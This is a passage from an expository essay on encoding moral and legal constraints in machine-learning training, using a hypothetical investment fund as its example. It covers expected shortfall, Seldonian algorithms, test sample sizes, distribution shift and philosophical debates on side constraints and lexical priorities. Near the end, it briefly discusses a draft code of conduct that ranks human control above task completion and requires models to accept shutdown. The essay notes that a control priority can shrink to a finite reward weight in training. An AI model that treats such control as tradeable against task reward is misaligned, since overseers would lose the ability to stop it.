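| Separate score for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the methods look the same on average and differ only in their worst episodes. The fixed-weight agent is a poor example of this because it killed nearly twice as often on average as the other two, so it would have had more bad episodes anyway. The other two agents are a fairer comparison because they killed at almost the same average rate, and the difference between their worst episodes is real but small.

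The difference was larger under the rule about wood, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 3.73 violations with a limit on the average and 1.14 with separate scores. But the agent with separate scores had more than one violation in 10% of its episodes. If those episodes had been spread evenly over its three training runs, the worst tenth would have averaged at least two violations. Most of those episodes must therefore have come from one or two runs, and three runs are too few to show how often that happens. The rule about distant attacks didn't test either method, because even the unrestricted agent hardly ever broke it.

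For a complete ban on killing, the simplest method did nearly as well. A kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent, so a ten-point penalty outweighed it, and the agent killed in only about 1% of episodes. Scoring each episode separately matters more when a clause limits how much of a behaviour is allowed in each episode rather than banning it.

A supervised system can use the same idea if its designer decides what counts as an episode, such as a month or a client's account. Suppose each client may have at most 5% of their money in mining, and the fund puts 10% of one client's account in mining and none of another's. The average across the two accounts is 5%, so a hinge penalty on the average is zero. Applying the hinge to each account before averaging gives an excess of 2.5 percentage points. The average is the right quantity to limit for carbon emissions, because one account's excess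 cancels another's saving.

### The mean of the worst cases

Banks have long measured risk by expected shortfall, the mean of the worst cases. The designer chooses what share of cases to include. For the two trading systems, the number of illegal trades per day is:

| | One illegal trade every day | All on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all days | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of days | 1 | 10 |
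| Mean of the worst 1% of days | 1 | 100 |

Training can use this measure through a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For violations v and a worst share α, expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all possible cutoffs t, of

t + (1/α) × average of max(0, v − t)

For the system with one terrible day and α = 10%, the best cutoff is zero, which gives an expected shortfall of 10 × 1 = 10. Only cases above the cutoff contribute to the slope, so gradient descent concentrates on the worst days. This makes training noisier, because if α is 1% and each training step uses 64 examples, many steps will include none of the worst cases. Expected shortfall is also an average, so limiting it to 10 over the worst tenth of days would allow the day with 100 illegal trades.

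Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026), in *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, apply the measure to moral scores. They give each decision a score from a weighted sum of its consequences, the intention behind it and the principles it upholds or violates. A low score is bad. They then add a term for the lowest scores to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × expected moral shortfall

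They tested this on records of 770 graduate school applicants and 32,582 loan applicants. The number θ is meant to set the share of morally worst cases that the term covers.

| Method | Accuracy, admissions | Accuracy, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with no moral term | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Moral term, θ = 0.05 | 97.4% | 91.0% |
| Moral term, θ = 0.08 | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| Moral term, θ = 1 | 58.2% | 79.5% |
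| Moral rule overrides the network | 57.9% | 69.5% |

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that a small θ adds ethical competence with little loss of accuracy. Their results support only the claim about accuracy. They report five measures of how well the network predicts, but do not report whether the worst-treated applicants fared better. A network unaffected by the moral term would also have kept its accuracy.

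The printed formula adds the cutoff where the standard version for low scores subtracts it, so lowering the cutoff always lowers the result. It also divides by 1 − θ, so it is undefined in the row where θ is 1.

The moral scores depend on choices Aijaz and colleagues made by hand. They set the severity of rejecting a student to the average of the student's test score and grades, so turning away a strong student counts as a greater harm than turning away a weak one. They judge intention partly by the applicant's personal statement. For loans, severity is the loan amount divided by income. The researchers acknowledge that others could choose differently and that real use would require ethicists. Expected shortfall can direct training towards the lowest scores, but if the scores mostly measure academic merit, it will protect applicants with good grades.

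### Limits that hold only on the training data

An average and an expected shortfall both describe the cases in the data, and new cases can differ by chance alone. Suppose a bank's model approves 53% of all qualified applicants in group X and 47% in group Y, a true gap of six percentage points. In a sample of 500 qualified applicants from each group, there is about a 3% chance that the gap will be zero or favour Y. Training makes such luck much more likely to matter, because it compares many models and favours those that look fair on the sample. Among 100 models with a true gap of six points, about three would show no gap or one favouring Y.

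A higher penalty weight does not solve this. It puts more pressure on the violation in the sample, which may already be zero.

One remedy is to assume that the sample is somewhat unrepresentative. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the worst unfairness over all populations that differ from the sample by no more than a chosen amount. In one test, repeated 10,000 times, the researchers drew 1,000 records from a home-equity credit dataset, trained a classifier and compared its measured unfairness with the figure for the full dataset. The worst-case estimate was usually higher than the full-dataset figure. A designer who limits the worst-case estimate therefore has some protection against an unlucky sample, provided the chosen amount is large enough.

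### Seldonian algorithms

Another remedy is to keep some data out of training and refuse to release any model that fails a test on it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call methods that guarantee this kind of protection Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

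1. The user supplies a violation measure, g, which is zero or negative when behaviour is acceptable, and an error probability, δ, such as 5%.
2. The program divides the data. In the first versions, 20% went to choosing a model and 80% to testing it.
3. Using the first part, the program looks for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test.
4. Using the second part, it calculates a cautious upper estimate of that model's violation.
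5. If the estimate is zero or less, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

For a limit of 5% on the average violation, g is the average minus 5%. If each violation lies between 0 and 1, one suitable upper estimate of the average, from a result called Hoeffding's inequality, is

observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the second term is about 3.9 percentage points. A model with an observed average of 1% passes, and one with 2% fails, even though 2% is well below the limit.

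The test needs separate data because an unfair model can look fair by chance on the data used to select it. If 100 bad models each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.4%. A designer with only a few candidates can instead test them all on the same data and make the test stricter by dividing δ by the number of candidates.

An error probability of 5% means that if people repeated the whole procedure with fresh data, at most 5% of the attempts would return a model that exceeds the limit. It doesn't mean that the model may break the rule 5% of the time, or that 95% of the returned models are acceptable. If the user asks for something impossible, nearly every attempt will return no model, and any returned model will exceed the limit.

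Returning nothing is useful when there is something to fall back on. A fund, for example, can keep its existing system or hold cash. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit applications in which the program must produce a decision.

### What the experiments found

In a test with invented job applicants, the strict version needed about 500,000 examples before it returned a model more often than not. A version based on Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, needed about 1,500. Thomas and colleagues call such approximate versions quasi-Seldonian.

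They then used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 barely changed this difference. A weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04, below the limit of 0.05, but the uncertainty was too large to be 95% sure that the model met the limit. The quasi-Seldonian method had a difference of 0.03, and its predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

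*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), the published version of the work, added tests of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian methods stayed within the limits set for them, while each of two leading fairness methods of the time broke at least one. In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. A conventional algorithm often recommended treatment that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment using one to five months of data. The researchers presented these experiments as demonstrations of the framework, not as systems ready for use.

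Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They added a final test to the approach of Dai and colleagues, who had trained a chatbot to be helpful within a limit on harm. Training used a stricter limit than the final test, so that models would be likely to pass. In one comparison at five levels of strictness, models trained this way met every limit, while models trained without these additions failed to meet the two strictest. The comparison used only one training run at each level, and the limit covers only average harm, as Dai and colleagues' did.

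*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the models it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. A fund that buys a finished model can still test it on fresh data and reject it, but testing won't repair the model.

### How many clean cases are enough

Tests of a ban should measure the probability of a violation. For example, *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing automatic controllers, guarantees with a chosen confidence that the probability of meeting a situation in which the controller breaks a safety rule or performs worse than promised is at most ε.

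The number of cases needed follows from a short calculation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean cases to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p

| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
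| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

For 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, the number of violation-free cases needed rises to about 46,000. If the tester plans for 95% confidence but allows one violation, the test needs about 47,000 cases. No number of violation-free cases can show that the rate is zero.

The same formula applies to the language-model study. Chittepu and colleagues repeated their procedure 30 times with δ = 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 10% of the time.

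The standard Seldonian tests do badly with rare violations. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million clean cases, because it has to hold for any distribution of violation scores between 0 and 1. The t-test is too lenient. It bases its safety margin on how much the test cases vary, so if they are all clean, the margin is zero and the model passes however few cases there were. A system that breaks the rule once in 1,000 trades, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 cases because none of them happens to contain a violation. For yes-or-no violations, the designer should use the exact calculation in the table.

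That calculation assumes independent cases. A fund may place 500 orders in a morning to build one position, and if the company is barred, all 500 are illegal for the same reason. If each day's portfolio counts as one independent case, collecting 30,000 cases would take 120 years at 250 trading days a year. A simulator can generate cases faster, but the result then applies to the simulator's companies and markets.

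The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every violation. If investigators find only half the cases of forced labour, 30,000 clean results rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000 but not 1 in 10,000. Testers can look for violations more efficiently by choosing difficult companies, such as those just below the recogniser's cutoff, but they can't treat the violation rate among those companies as the rate among ordinary trades.

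### When conditions change

Even a large, careful test applies only to conditions like those it was run in. Suppose the fund's recogniser lets through 1 violation per 1,000 purchases of mining shares and 1 per 50,000 purchases of other shares. If 5% of purchases are of mining shares, the overall rate is about 0.7 in 10,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. Metal prices then rise, the forecaster starts to favour mining, and mining shares grow to 40% of purchases. The overall rate is now about 4 in 10,000, although the recogniser hasn't changed.

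A change of supplier can be harder to notice. If a clothing company moves its orders to a factory that uses forced labour, the correct label changes, but the inputs, such as its share price and accounts, may look the same. A new entry on a sanctions list can also outlaw a share that was legal in every test case.

Research on fairness provides evidence of such failures. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses census data from US states to show that when a model trained to predict income in 2014 is still in use in 2018, its accuracy can fall while the gap between groups grows.

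Some fairness measures withstand particular changes better than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens when an outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but the mix of characteristics among people in that group with the same outcome does not change. Suppose a bank approves 90% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would not, in both groups. If half of each group would repay, the bank approves 55% of each. If a recession reduces the share who would repay to 30% in one group, the bank approves 41% of that group. Demographic parity now shows a gap of 14 percentage points. Equalised odds, which compares approval rates among people with the same outcome, still shows no gap.

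Designers can prepare for a change if they know roughly what form it will take. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for populations whose mix of groups will change. The user states the future proportions or a range for them, and the program tests the model under those proportions and returns nothing if the result is too uncertain. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers guarantees for a whole range of group proportions, so the designer needn't know which will occur. Neither method would help if a supplier's conduct changed in ways the data did not show.

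### What to monitor after release

Counting violations is necessary but slow. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen trades a month. If the true rate is at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the probability of finding two violations in the same month is about 0.5%, so finding two would justify stopping the system. But if the rate rises tenfold, reviewers have a 37% chance of finding none in the first month and a 5% chance of finding none in the first three.

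So the fund also needs to watch for changes that make violations more likely. It can compare the mix of industries and countries in its purchases with the mix in the test, and track how many companies score just below the recogniser's cutoff. A rise in the number of orders the final filter blocks would be another warning.

The random review must include companies that the recogniser rated as clean, because its scores can't show what it misses. Reviewers should record violations by day and by client as well as in total, because a good yearly total can hide one very bad day. The fund should also decide before release which results will make it stop trading or return to its previous system, because after a bad month, people whose pay depends on the system's profits will be tempted to blame bad luck.

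## Whether a moral requirement can be represented as a cost

A penalty turns the ban on forced labour into what Cooter calls a price. Many people would object that no profit could make investing in forced labour acceptable. They may be right, but there is a serious case for treating moral requirements as costs.

### The case for costs

A fund that refuses to state an exchange rate usually has one anyway. Suppose its investigators could find one more abusive company for an extra $50,000 a year. If the fund declines to pay, it has in effect decided that avoiding one abusive investment is worth less than $50,000. Any organisation with a limited budget makes decisions like this. Publishing the figure at least lets clients and workers' groups dispute it.

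A stated rate also exposes inconsistency. Suppose the fund's share desk pays $100,000 for each abusive investment it avoids, while its bond desk refuses to pay $10,000 to avoid one. Spending the same $100,000 at the bond desk would avoid about ten abusive investments instead of one.

Consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its outcome is, have a deeper reason to represent moral requirements as costs. They think ethics requires weighing outcomes against each other, so they see a well-chosen penalty weight λ as an accurate statement of the requirement.

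However, the budget argument shows only that a fund limits what it will spend to prevent wrongs, not that it would commit them for a price. A fund that won't pay $50,000 to uncover hidden abuse might still refuse to invest in a company it knows to be abusive, no matter how much money it was offered.

### Committing one violation to prevent two

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of rights on the difference between goals and constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A goal of minimising the total number of rights violations would permit someone to violate one person's rights whenever doing so prevented two similar violations by other people. Nozick proposed treating rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He argued that society consists of separate people with their own lives, so there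 is no larger social being whose gains could make up for the loss to the person sacrificed.

Under this distinction, a penalty on total violations is the wrong kind. For example, two companies may be about to defraud their investors, and the fund could scare the investors away by publishing a forged report. If the penalty counts every fraud in the market, it is λ for publishing the forgery and 2λ for staying silent, so the fund commits the fraud.

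The designer can repair this by counting only the fund's own violations. The forgery then incurs a penalty of λ, and silence incurs none. But the problem returns when the fund's violations happen at different times. Suppose the fund has placed two orders for sanctioned shares that will go through next month, and it can cancel both only by making an illegal payment to the broker today. A system that minimises the fund's violations over time will make the payment, whereas a side constraint against illegal payments forbids it.

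The designer can also solve this case by counting still more narrowly, scoring each decision only by the violation it commits itself. Refusing to pay then incurs no penalty today. Supervised training often works this way without anyone planning it. The network that outputs monthly holdings receives a separate penalty for each month in its training data, and its choice for March doesn't change the facts it faces in April. By contrast, a reinforcement learner that adds up rewards over time has an incentive to make the illegal payment.

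Even supervised training can trade one violation for another, because it minimises an average over all the examples and the same parameters determine the holdings in every month. If a small change in the parameters adds $1 million of C in March but removes $1 million in both April and May, training will tend to make that change. The designers have therefore chosen a procedure that allows this exchange, even though the network never commits one violation in order to prevent two.

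Not everyone thinks such exchanges are wrong. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen describes a woman who can save a friend from a racist beating only by breaking into someone's room to learn where the attack will happen. An absolute constraint against break-ins would require her to let the beating go ahead. Sen proposes including respect for rights among the goals used to judge outcomes. He also allows the person who acts to judge an outcome differently from a bystander, so that her own violations can count for more.

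Both ideas fit easily into a loss function. Let a break-in or a fraud count as 1 and a beating as 50, and multiply the agent's own violations by ten. The break-in then counts as 10 against 50 for the beating, so the woman should go in. The forged report counts as 10 against 2 for the two frauds, so the fund should stay silent. But it should publish the forgery if that would prevent eleven frauds. Sen's view is probably the one that a penalty with carefully chosen weights represents best.

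### Recasting constraints as rankings

Some philosophers argue that a ranking of outcomes can also represent Nozick's constraints. To consequentialise a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the highest-ranked option always gives the theory's verdicts. For a rule against fraud, the outcome in which I commit one fraud now must rank below the outcome in which other people commit two. James Dreier (1993) argued that such rankings, which depend on who is acting and when, can capture constraints. Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), defends the broader claim that every plausible moral theory can be consequentialised.

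Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every theory can be recast in this way. If every conceivable theory counted as consequentialist, the word would exclude nothing. Brown therefore counts a theory as consequentialist only if its ranking is the same for all agents, every situation contains at least one permissible option, and its verdicts in different situations fit a single ranking. Dreier's rankings can differ between agents, so they fail the first condition. A theory on which some tragic situations leave no permissible option fails the second, because any finite list of ranked options has a best one.

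A rescue case shows how moral judgements can fail to fit a single ranking. Suppose you can save a trapped child only by losing both arms. Many people think you may either make the sacrifice or refuse. Now suppose two children are trapped, and the same sacrifice could save one or both. You may still refuse, and you may save both, but it seems wrong to save only one. No fixed ranking fits both cases, because refusing and saving one child must rank equally in the first, where both are permissible, while refusing must rank higher in the second, where saving only one is wrong. A defender of the claim that every moral theory ranks outcomes can let the ranking change with the options available, but the claim then has much less content.

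For someone training a model, the recasting is both easy and unhelpful. If an expert has already sorted all possible outputs, a loss of 0 for permitted ones and 1 for forbidden ones reproduces the verdicts exactly. Many other losses have the same minimum:

| Holding in C | Yes-or-no loss | Loss in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| $6 million | 1 | 6 |

Both losses are lowest when the holding is zero, so philosophers would call them equivalent ways to restate the ban. But gradient descent can use only the second. Deep networks also rarely reach the exact minimum, so their behaviour depends on how the loss ranks the wrong answers, and a theory that only divides acts into right and wrong doesn't provide that ranking.

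*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, August 2026) argues that a reward can't directly represent whether an action is right or wrong, because rewards come in degrees and rightness and wrongness don't. A reward can represent how good an action is, or how strong a reason for it is, since those do come in degrees. The same is true of a loss, so a designer who wants to train a model on a prohibition must invent degrees of violation that the prohibition itself may not contain.

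### Finite and infinite weights

In a footnote, Nozick anticipated the idea of recasting a moral requirement as a cost. Someone could include "my violating a right" among her goals and give it an infinite negative weight, so that no amount of good could outweigh it. He dismissed this as a gimmick. In a loss function, it also creates a dilemma about λ, the penalty weight.

With a finite weight, a large enough profit buys the violation, as when a higher return brought the barred security back into the portfolio.

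An infinite weight would rule out almost every option, because even the slightest risk of a violation makes the expected penalty infinite. Almost any company might have a hidden supplier that uses forced labour, and even if the probability is one in a billion, the expected penalty for buying its shares is infinite. Holding cash doesn't help, because the bank may lend to such a company. The fund also can't use the expected penalty to find the least bad option, since it is infinite for both a one-in-a-billion chance and a 50% chance. Options with no risk cause a different problem. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity multiplied by zero gives an error value called "not a number", so one portfolio with no violations could ruin a training run.

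The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a problem that consequentialists share with absolutists, in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit or harm comes to dominate every decision. A consequentialist fund would face this problem if a trade had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a war. But a finite weight at least lets a designer calculate how small a risk the system will ignore.

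### How likely a violation must be

If an absolutist applied the ban only when a violation is certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing about a supply chain is certain. A more natural proposal is a threshold, under which the fund may invest if a company is at least 95% likely to be clean and otherwise may not, whatever the profit.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised a well-known objection to thresholds. Its central example is a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he is acting on purpose. Suppose that morality forbids killing an innocent person but permits killing a murderer to stop him, and that the threshold is 95%. Suppose also that there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group, and that in each case there is a 96%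 chance that shooting would not kill an innocent man. Each shot passes the threshold. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that neither shot kills an innocent man is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so shooting both skiers fails it. We may therefore take each shot but not both, even though shooting both skiers consists only of the two permitted acts.

The fund would face the same contradiction in its routine decisions. Two companies that are each 96% likely to be clean both pass, but a portfolio of the two does not. In a portfolio of seventeen such companies, it is more likely than not that at least one is abusive.

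Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim against being shot while innocent, and a 96% chance of guilt is high enough to satisfy that claim. The two skiers together do not form a third being whose claim the pair of shots could violate. The 92% figure is correct, but on this view it doesn't affect whether the shots are permissible.

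The reply fits forced labour fairly well, because workers in different companies have separate claims. But it also lets the fund buy all seventeen companies even though one of them is probably abusive. Applied strictly, it permits even more within a single company. If each of 100 workers is independently 99% likely to be there freely, each one passes a 95% threshold, although there is a 63% chance that at least one is being forced to work. The reply helps little with sanctions, where the law doesn't protect particular individuals from the fund's purchase. For a clause of that kind, it seems right to limit the probability of a violation anywhere in the portfolio.

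Sergio Tenenbaum questions an earlier step. Most writers treat a risky act as a weaker version of a certain one and multiply the value of the outcome by its probability. Tenenbaum thinks a theory built on what people intentionally do should reject this multiplication, because someone who doesn't know whether she can bring about a result has different actions available to her from someone who does. Knowingly financing forced labour, for example, is a different act from investing, after a proper investigation, in a company that may turn out to be abusive. A duty of care can govern the second act without being a discounted version of the prohibition on the first.

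This matches how people usually judge investors, but it would be awkward to train a model this way. The violation measure would have to depend on what the fund knew and how carefully it investigated, not only on what it owned. Someone must also decide when a strong suspicion counts as knowledge, which brings back a problem much like choosing the threshold.

### A ceiling on what profit can justify

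Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, discuss the claim that you should save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. They argue that someone who accepts the claim can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory, in which every outcome has a finite value. This is possible if each extra headache prevented adds some value but the total never reaches the value of a life.

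A designer can put a similar ceiling on profit. Suppose the fund values a profit at

value = profit / (profit + $1 million)

which never reaches 1, and gives a violation a cost of 1,000. A trade is acceptable if its value exceeds 1,000 times the probability of a violation.

| Profit | Value | Highest acceptable probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a billion |
| $1 million | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
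| $999 million | 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000 |

This largely avoids the dilemma of the weight. No profit can justify a known violation, or even a 1-in-500 chance of one, but a one-in-a-billion risk no longer stops the fund from trading.

The ceiling costs the fund money, because it also changes choices that have nothing to do with ethics. A certain $1 million has a value of 0.5, while a 50% chance of $999 million has an expected value of 0.4995, so the fund would take the certain million. Jackson and Smith's difficulty also remains. Suppose the fund makes a thousand trades, each earning $1 million with a 1 in 2,500 probability of a violation. Each trade passes when judged alone, but together they fail, because their combined profit has a value of 0.999 and the expected penalty is 400. The designer still has to choose whether to apply the ceiling to each trade or to a whole year of trading.

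### Ranked priorities

The fund can also express a ban as a ranking, comparing portfolios first by violation and then by profit only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical order, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. John Rawls used one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to put basic liberties ahead of economic gains.

A program can train a model this way in two stages, first finding the lowest achievable violation and then minimising the task loss among models that achieve it. This works when many models share the lowest violation, but such ties are rare when the violation measure is continuous. A softmax network can always shrink its share of C a little further, so it would never finish the first stage. Rawls similarly noted that later moral principles never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite demands that people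 can fully meet. The designer can treat all violations below some small amount as equal, but with a tolerance of $1,000, the fund will break the ban by $999 for a one-cent profit.

A continuous lexical order can't be written as a single loss, a result usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. If a formula gave every portfolio a score that respected the ranking, the scores of the least and most profitable portfolios at each level of violation would mark the ends of an interval on the number line. Intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, and each would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of violation. But the levels are real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such formula exists.

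Large finite weights can imitate the order down to a chosen level of detail. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, use this method to score learning agents in 98 versions of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about a runaway tram. In one version, five people will die if the agent does nothing, three if it diverts the tram, and one if it pushes a bystander onto the track. One rule tells the agent to avoid harming anyone by a direct physical act, and another tells it to minimise deaths. If the designer wants to detect differences of 0.01 in how well an agent follows the higher rule, that rule gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The resulting scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

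| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding direct harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the tram | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights reproduce both rankings. A third rule above these two would need a weight of 20,200, and a fourth about two million, so a long list of rules would soon need weights that would be hard to train with. When two options differ on the higher rule by less than the chosen level of detail, the lower rule can outweigh it. For instance, a plan that saved everyone but carried a 0.2% chance of pushing somebody would score higher than diverting the tram, whereas a true lexical order would reject it. Allowing such small risks may be an advantage, since absolute rules have trouble with risk.

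Knoks and Slavkovik object to fixed rankings for a different reason. They discuss agents trained on several rewards in a strict order, one of which represents the agent's own achievement. They argue that having several rewards is better than having one, because reasons come in different kinds that people can't always add up. But the importance of a reason depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another case a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also warn about where achievement is ranked. If a fund ranked sanctions first, profit second and fair treatment of clients third, it would treat a client unfairly for one extra cent.

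Putting every moral value above profit would avoid that result but create other problems, because moral considerations don't always outweigh other considerations. Suppose someone promised to return a routine call by noon but calls at one because she is having lunch with an old friend who is in town for the day. She does a small wrong, but few people would tell her to give up the lunch. Similarly, if the fund ranked courtesy to clients above all profit, it would have to spend everything it earned on shortening their waiting times. Rawls himself thought that a lexical order could not be strictly correct in general, though it might be a useful approximation in special conditions.

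Human control of powerful AI systems may be one such condition. In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page document to guide model development from 2027.

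Accepting shutdown works as a top priority because it is definite and rarely requested, which leaves room for lower priorities. A broad aim of maximising human control would not, since a model could always increase control by asking for permission once more. The ranking also doesn't determine how to train a model to follow it. If engineers score a model's answers against the document and add those scores to a reward for finished tasks, control will again have a finite weight, even though the document gives it priority.

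### Values without a common scale

All of these methods assume that a designer can at least compare the things being ranked. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of valuable options are incommensurable, by which he meant that neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual argument for this possibility involves a small improvement. Suppose the fund's charitable arm can finance a hospital or protect a forest, and after careful thought its trustees judge that neither is better. If the two were equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Now suppose the hospital could treat one more patient a year. Many people would still not think it clearly better than the forest. The original options were therefore not equal, although neither was better.

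A loss can't represent that judgment. If neither option has a lower loss, their losses must be equal, and then the slightest improvement to the hospital gives it the lower loss. The program always ranks the two options as better, worse or equal, even when the trustees who supplied the values do not.

Some philosophers reply that the trustees are merely ignorant, or that "better" is vague. If one option is better but the trustees can't tell which, a correct loss could exist, though nobody would know how to write it. Ruth Chang instead argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. On her view, a hard choice of this kind needn't come from missing information, so collecting more labels would not resolve it.

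A designer can preserve some of this by using a range of weights. For example, the hospital might score 10 for health and 4 for nature, and the forest 4 for health and 7 for nature, while the trustees agree only that a point for nature is worth between 1 and 3 points for health.

| Option | Total if nature has weight 1 | Total if nature has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 14 | 22 |
| Improved hospital | 15 | 23 |
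| Forest | 11 | 25 |

The hospital wins at one end of the range of weights and the forest at the other, with or without the improvement. A program could choose by itself whenever one option wins at every weight, and refer the remaining cases to people. Ordinary gradient descent couldn't train the program on this rule alone, because it needs a single number to reduce.

Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. On his view, a person who would name a sum for giving up a friend has misunderstood friendship, or isn't much of a friend. Somebody might similarly say that a fund which calculates λ for forced labour has failed to take it seriously, even if λ is so high that the fund never invests. Chang argues instead, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), that people refuse the money because friendship is so much better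 than money, which is a comparison. If she is right, the analysts who refuse to name a price for forced labour may be expressing a ranking, and a strict limit would represent their view better than any weight.

### Doing right for no moral reason

Even if the weight is high enough that the fund never buys B, the fund avoids B only because buying it would raise the loss. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant thought the act had no moral worth because duty was not the motive.

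Knoks and Slavkovik explain the complaint through what philosophers call fittingness, or whether someone responds to a situation in the right way. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not. They apply a similar standard to the research example "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether baking a cake for three people or killing them is ethical. Its best policy is to ask and then do whichever earns the reward. They write that even when the resulting policy is moral, its morality "appears to be incidental", because the agent follows it to maximise expected reward.

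One answer is that the fund's network is a tool and, like a smoke alarm, doesn't need to care about the people it affects. The moral reasons belong to the people who chose the penalty, and the workers at B are no worse off if the network has no motives.

That answer is reasonable for praise and blame, but a system's reasons, or whatever takes their place, also affect what it does in new situations. Suppose the recogniser for forced labour has learned that abusive companies usually fail to publish an audit. It classifies every test case correctly, but then an abusive company publishes a false audit. A person who cared about the workers would want to know who had carried out the audit, but the recogniser has no such concern, so it passes the company.

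Testers can look for this weakness without settling whether machines have motives. They can change a morally relevant fact in an example, such as whether workers are free to leave, keep everything else the same, and check that the score changes. They can also change an irrelevant fact, such as the company's name, and check that the score stays the same. A recogniser that passes many such tests responds to the facts that make forced labour wrong.

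Knoks and Slavkovik note that a reward-trained agent can usually justify its action only by saying that it maximised the reward. A loss with separate terms allows a somewhat better explanation, since the fund can report that it rejected B, despite a high return, because of the forced-labour term. But this doesn't explain why forced labour counts against an investment. That explanation has to come from a moral theory, such as one based on suffering or on human dignity, and the two theories could support exactly the same weight.

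A single total also leaves out what people sometimes owe after a justified choice. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to save a drowning child does the right thing, but still has a reason to apologise to the friend. Once the terms of the loss are added up, the outweighed reason makes no further difference to the output. If the fund wants to compensate a client whose interests it rightly put second, its designers must keep the separate terms and write a rule for using them.

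### Whether training favours some moral theories

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and let philosophers decide later which values to load into the system. A reinforcement learner maximises a total over time under uncertainty, which is also what a utilitarian tries to do. Such systems will therefore probably be easier to align with moral theories based on maximising something than with theories based on rights. If so, the choice of training method already influences the choice of values.

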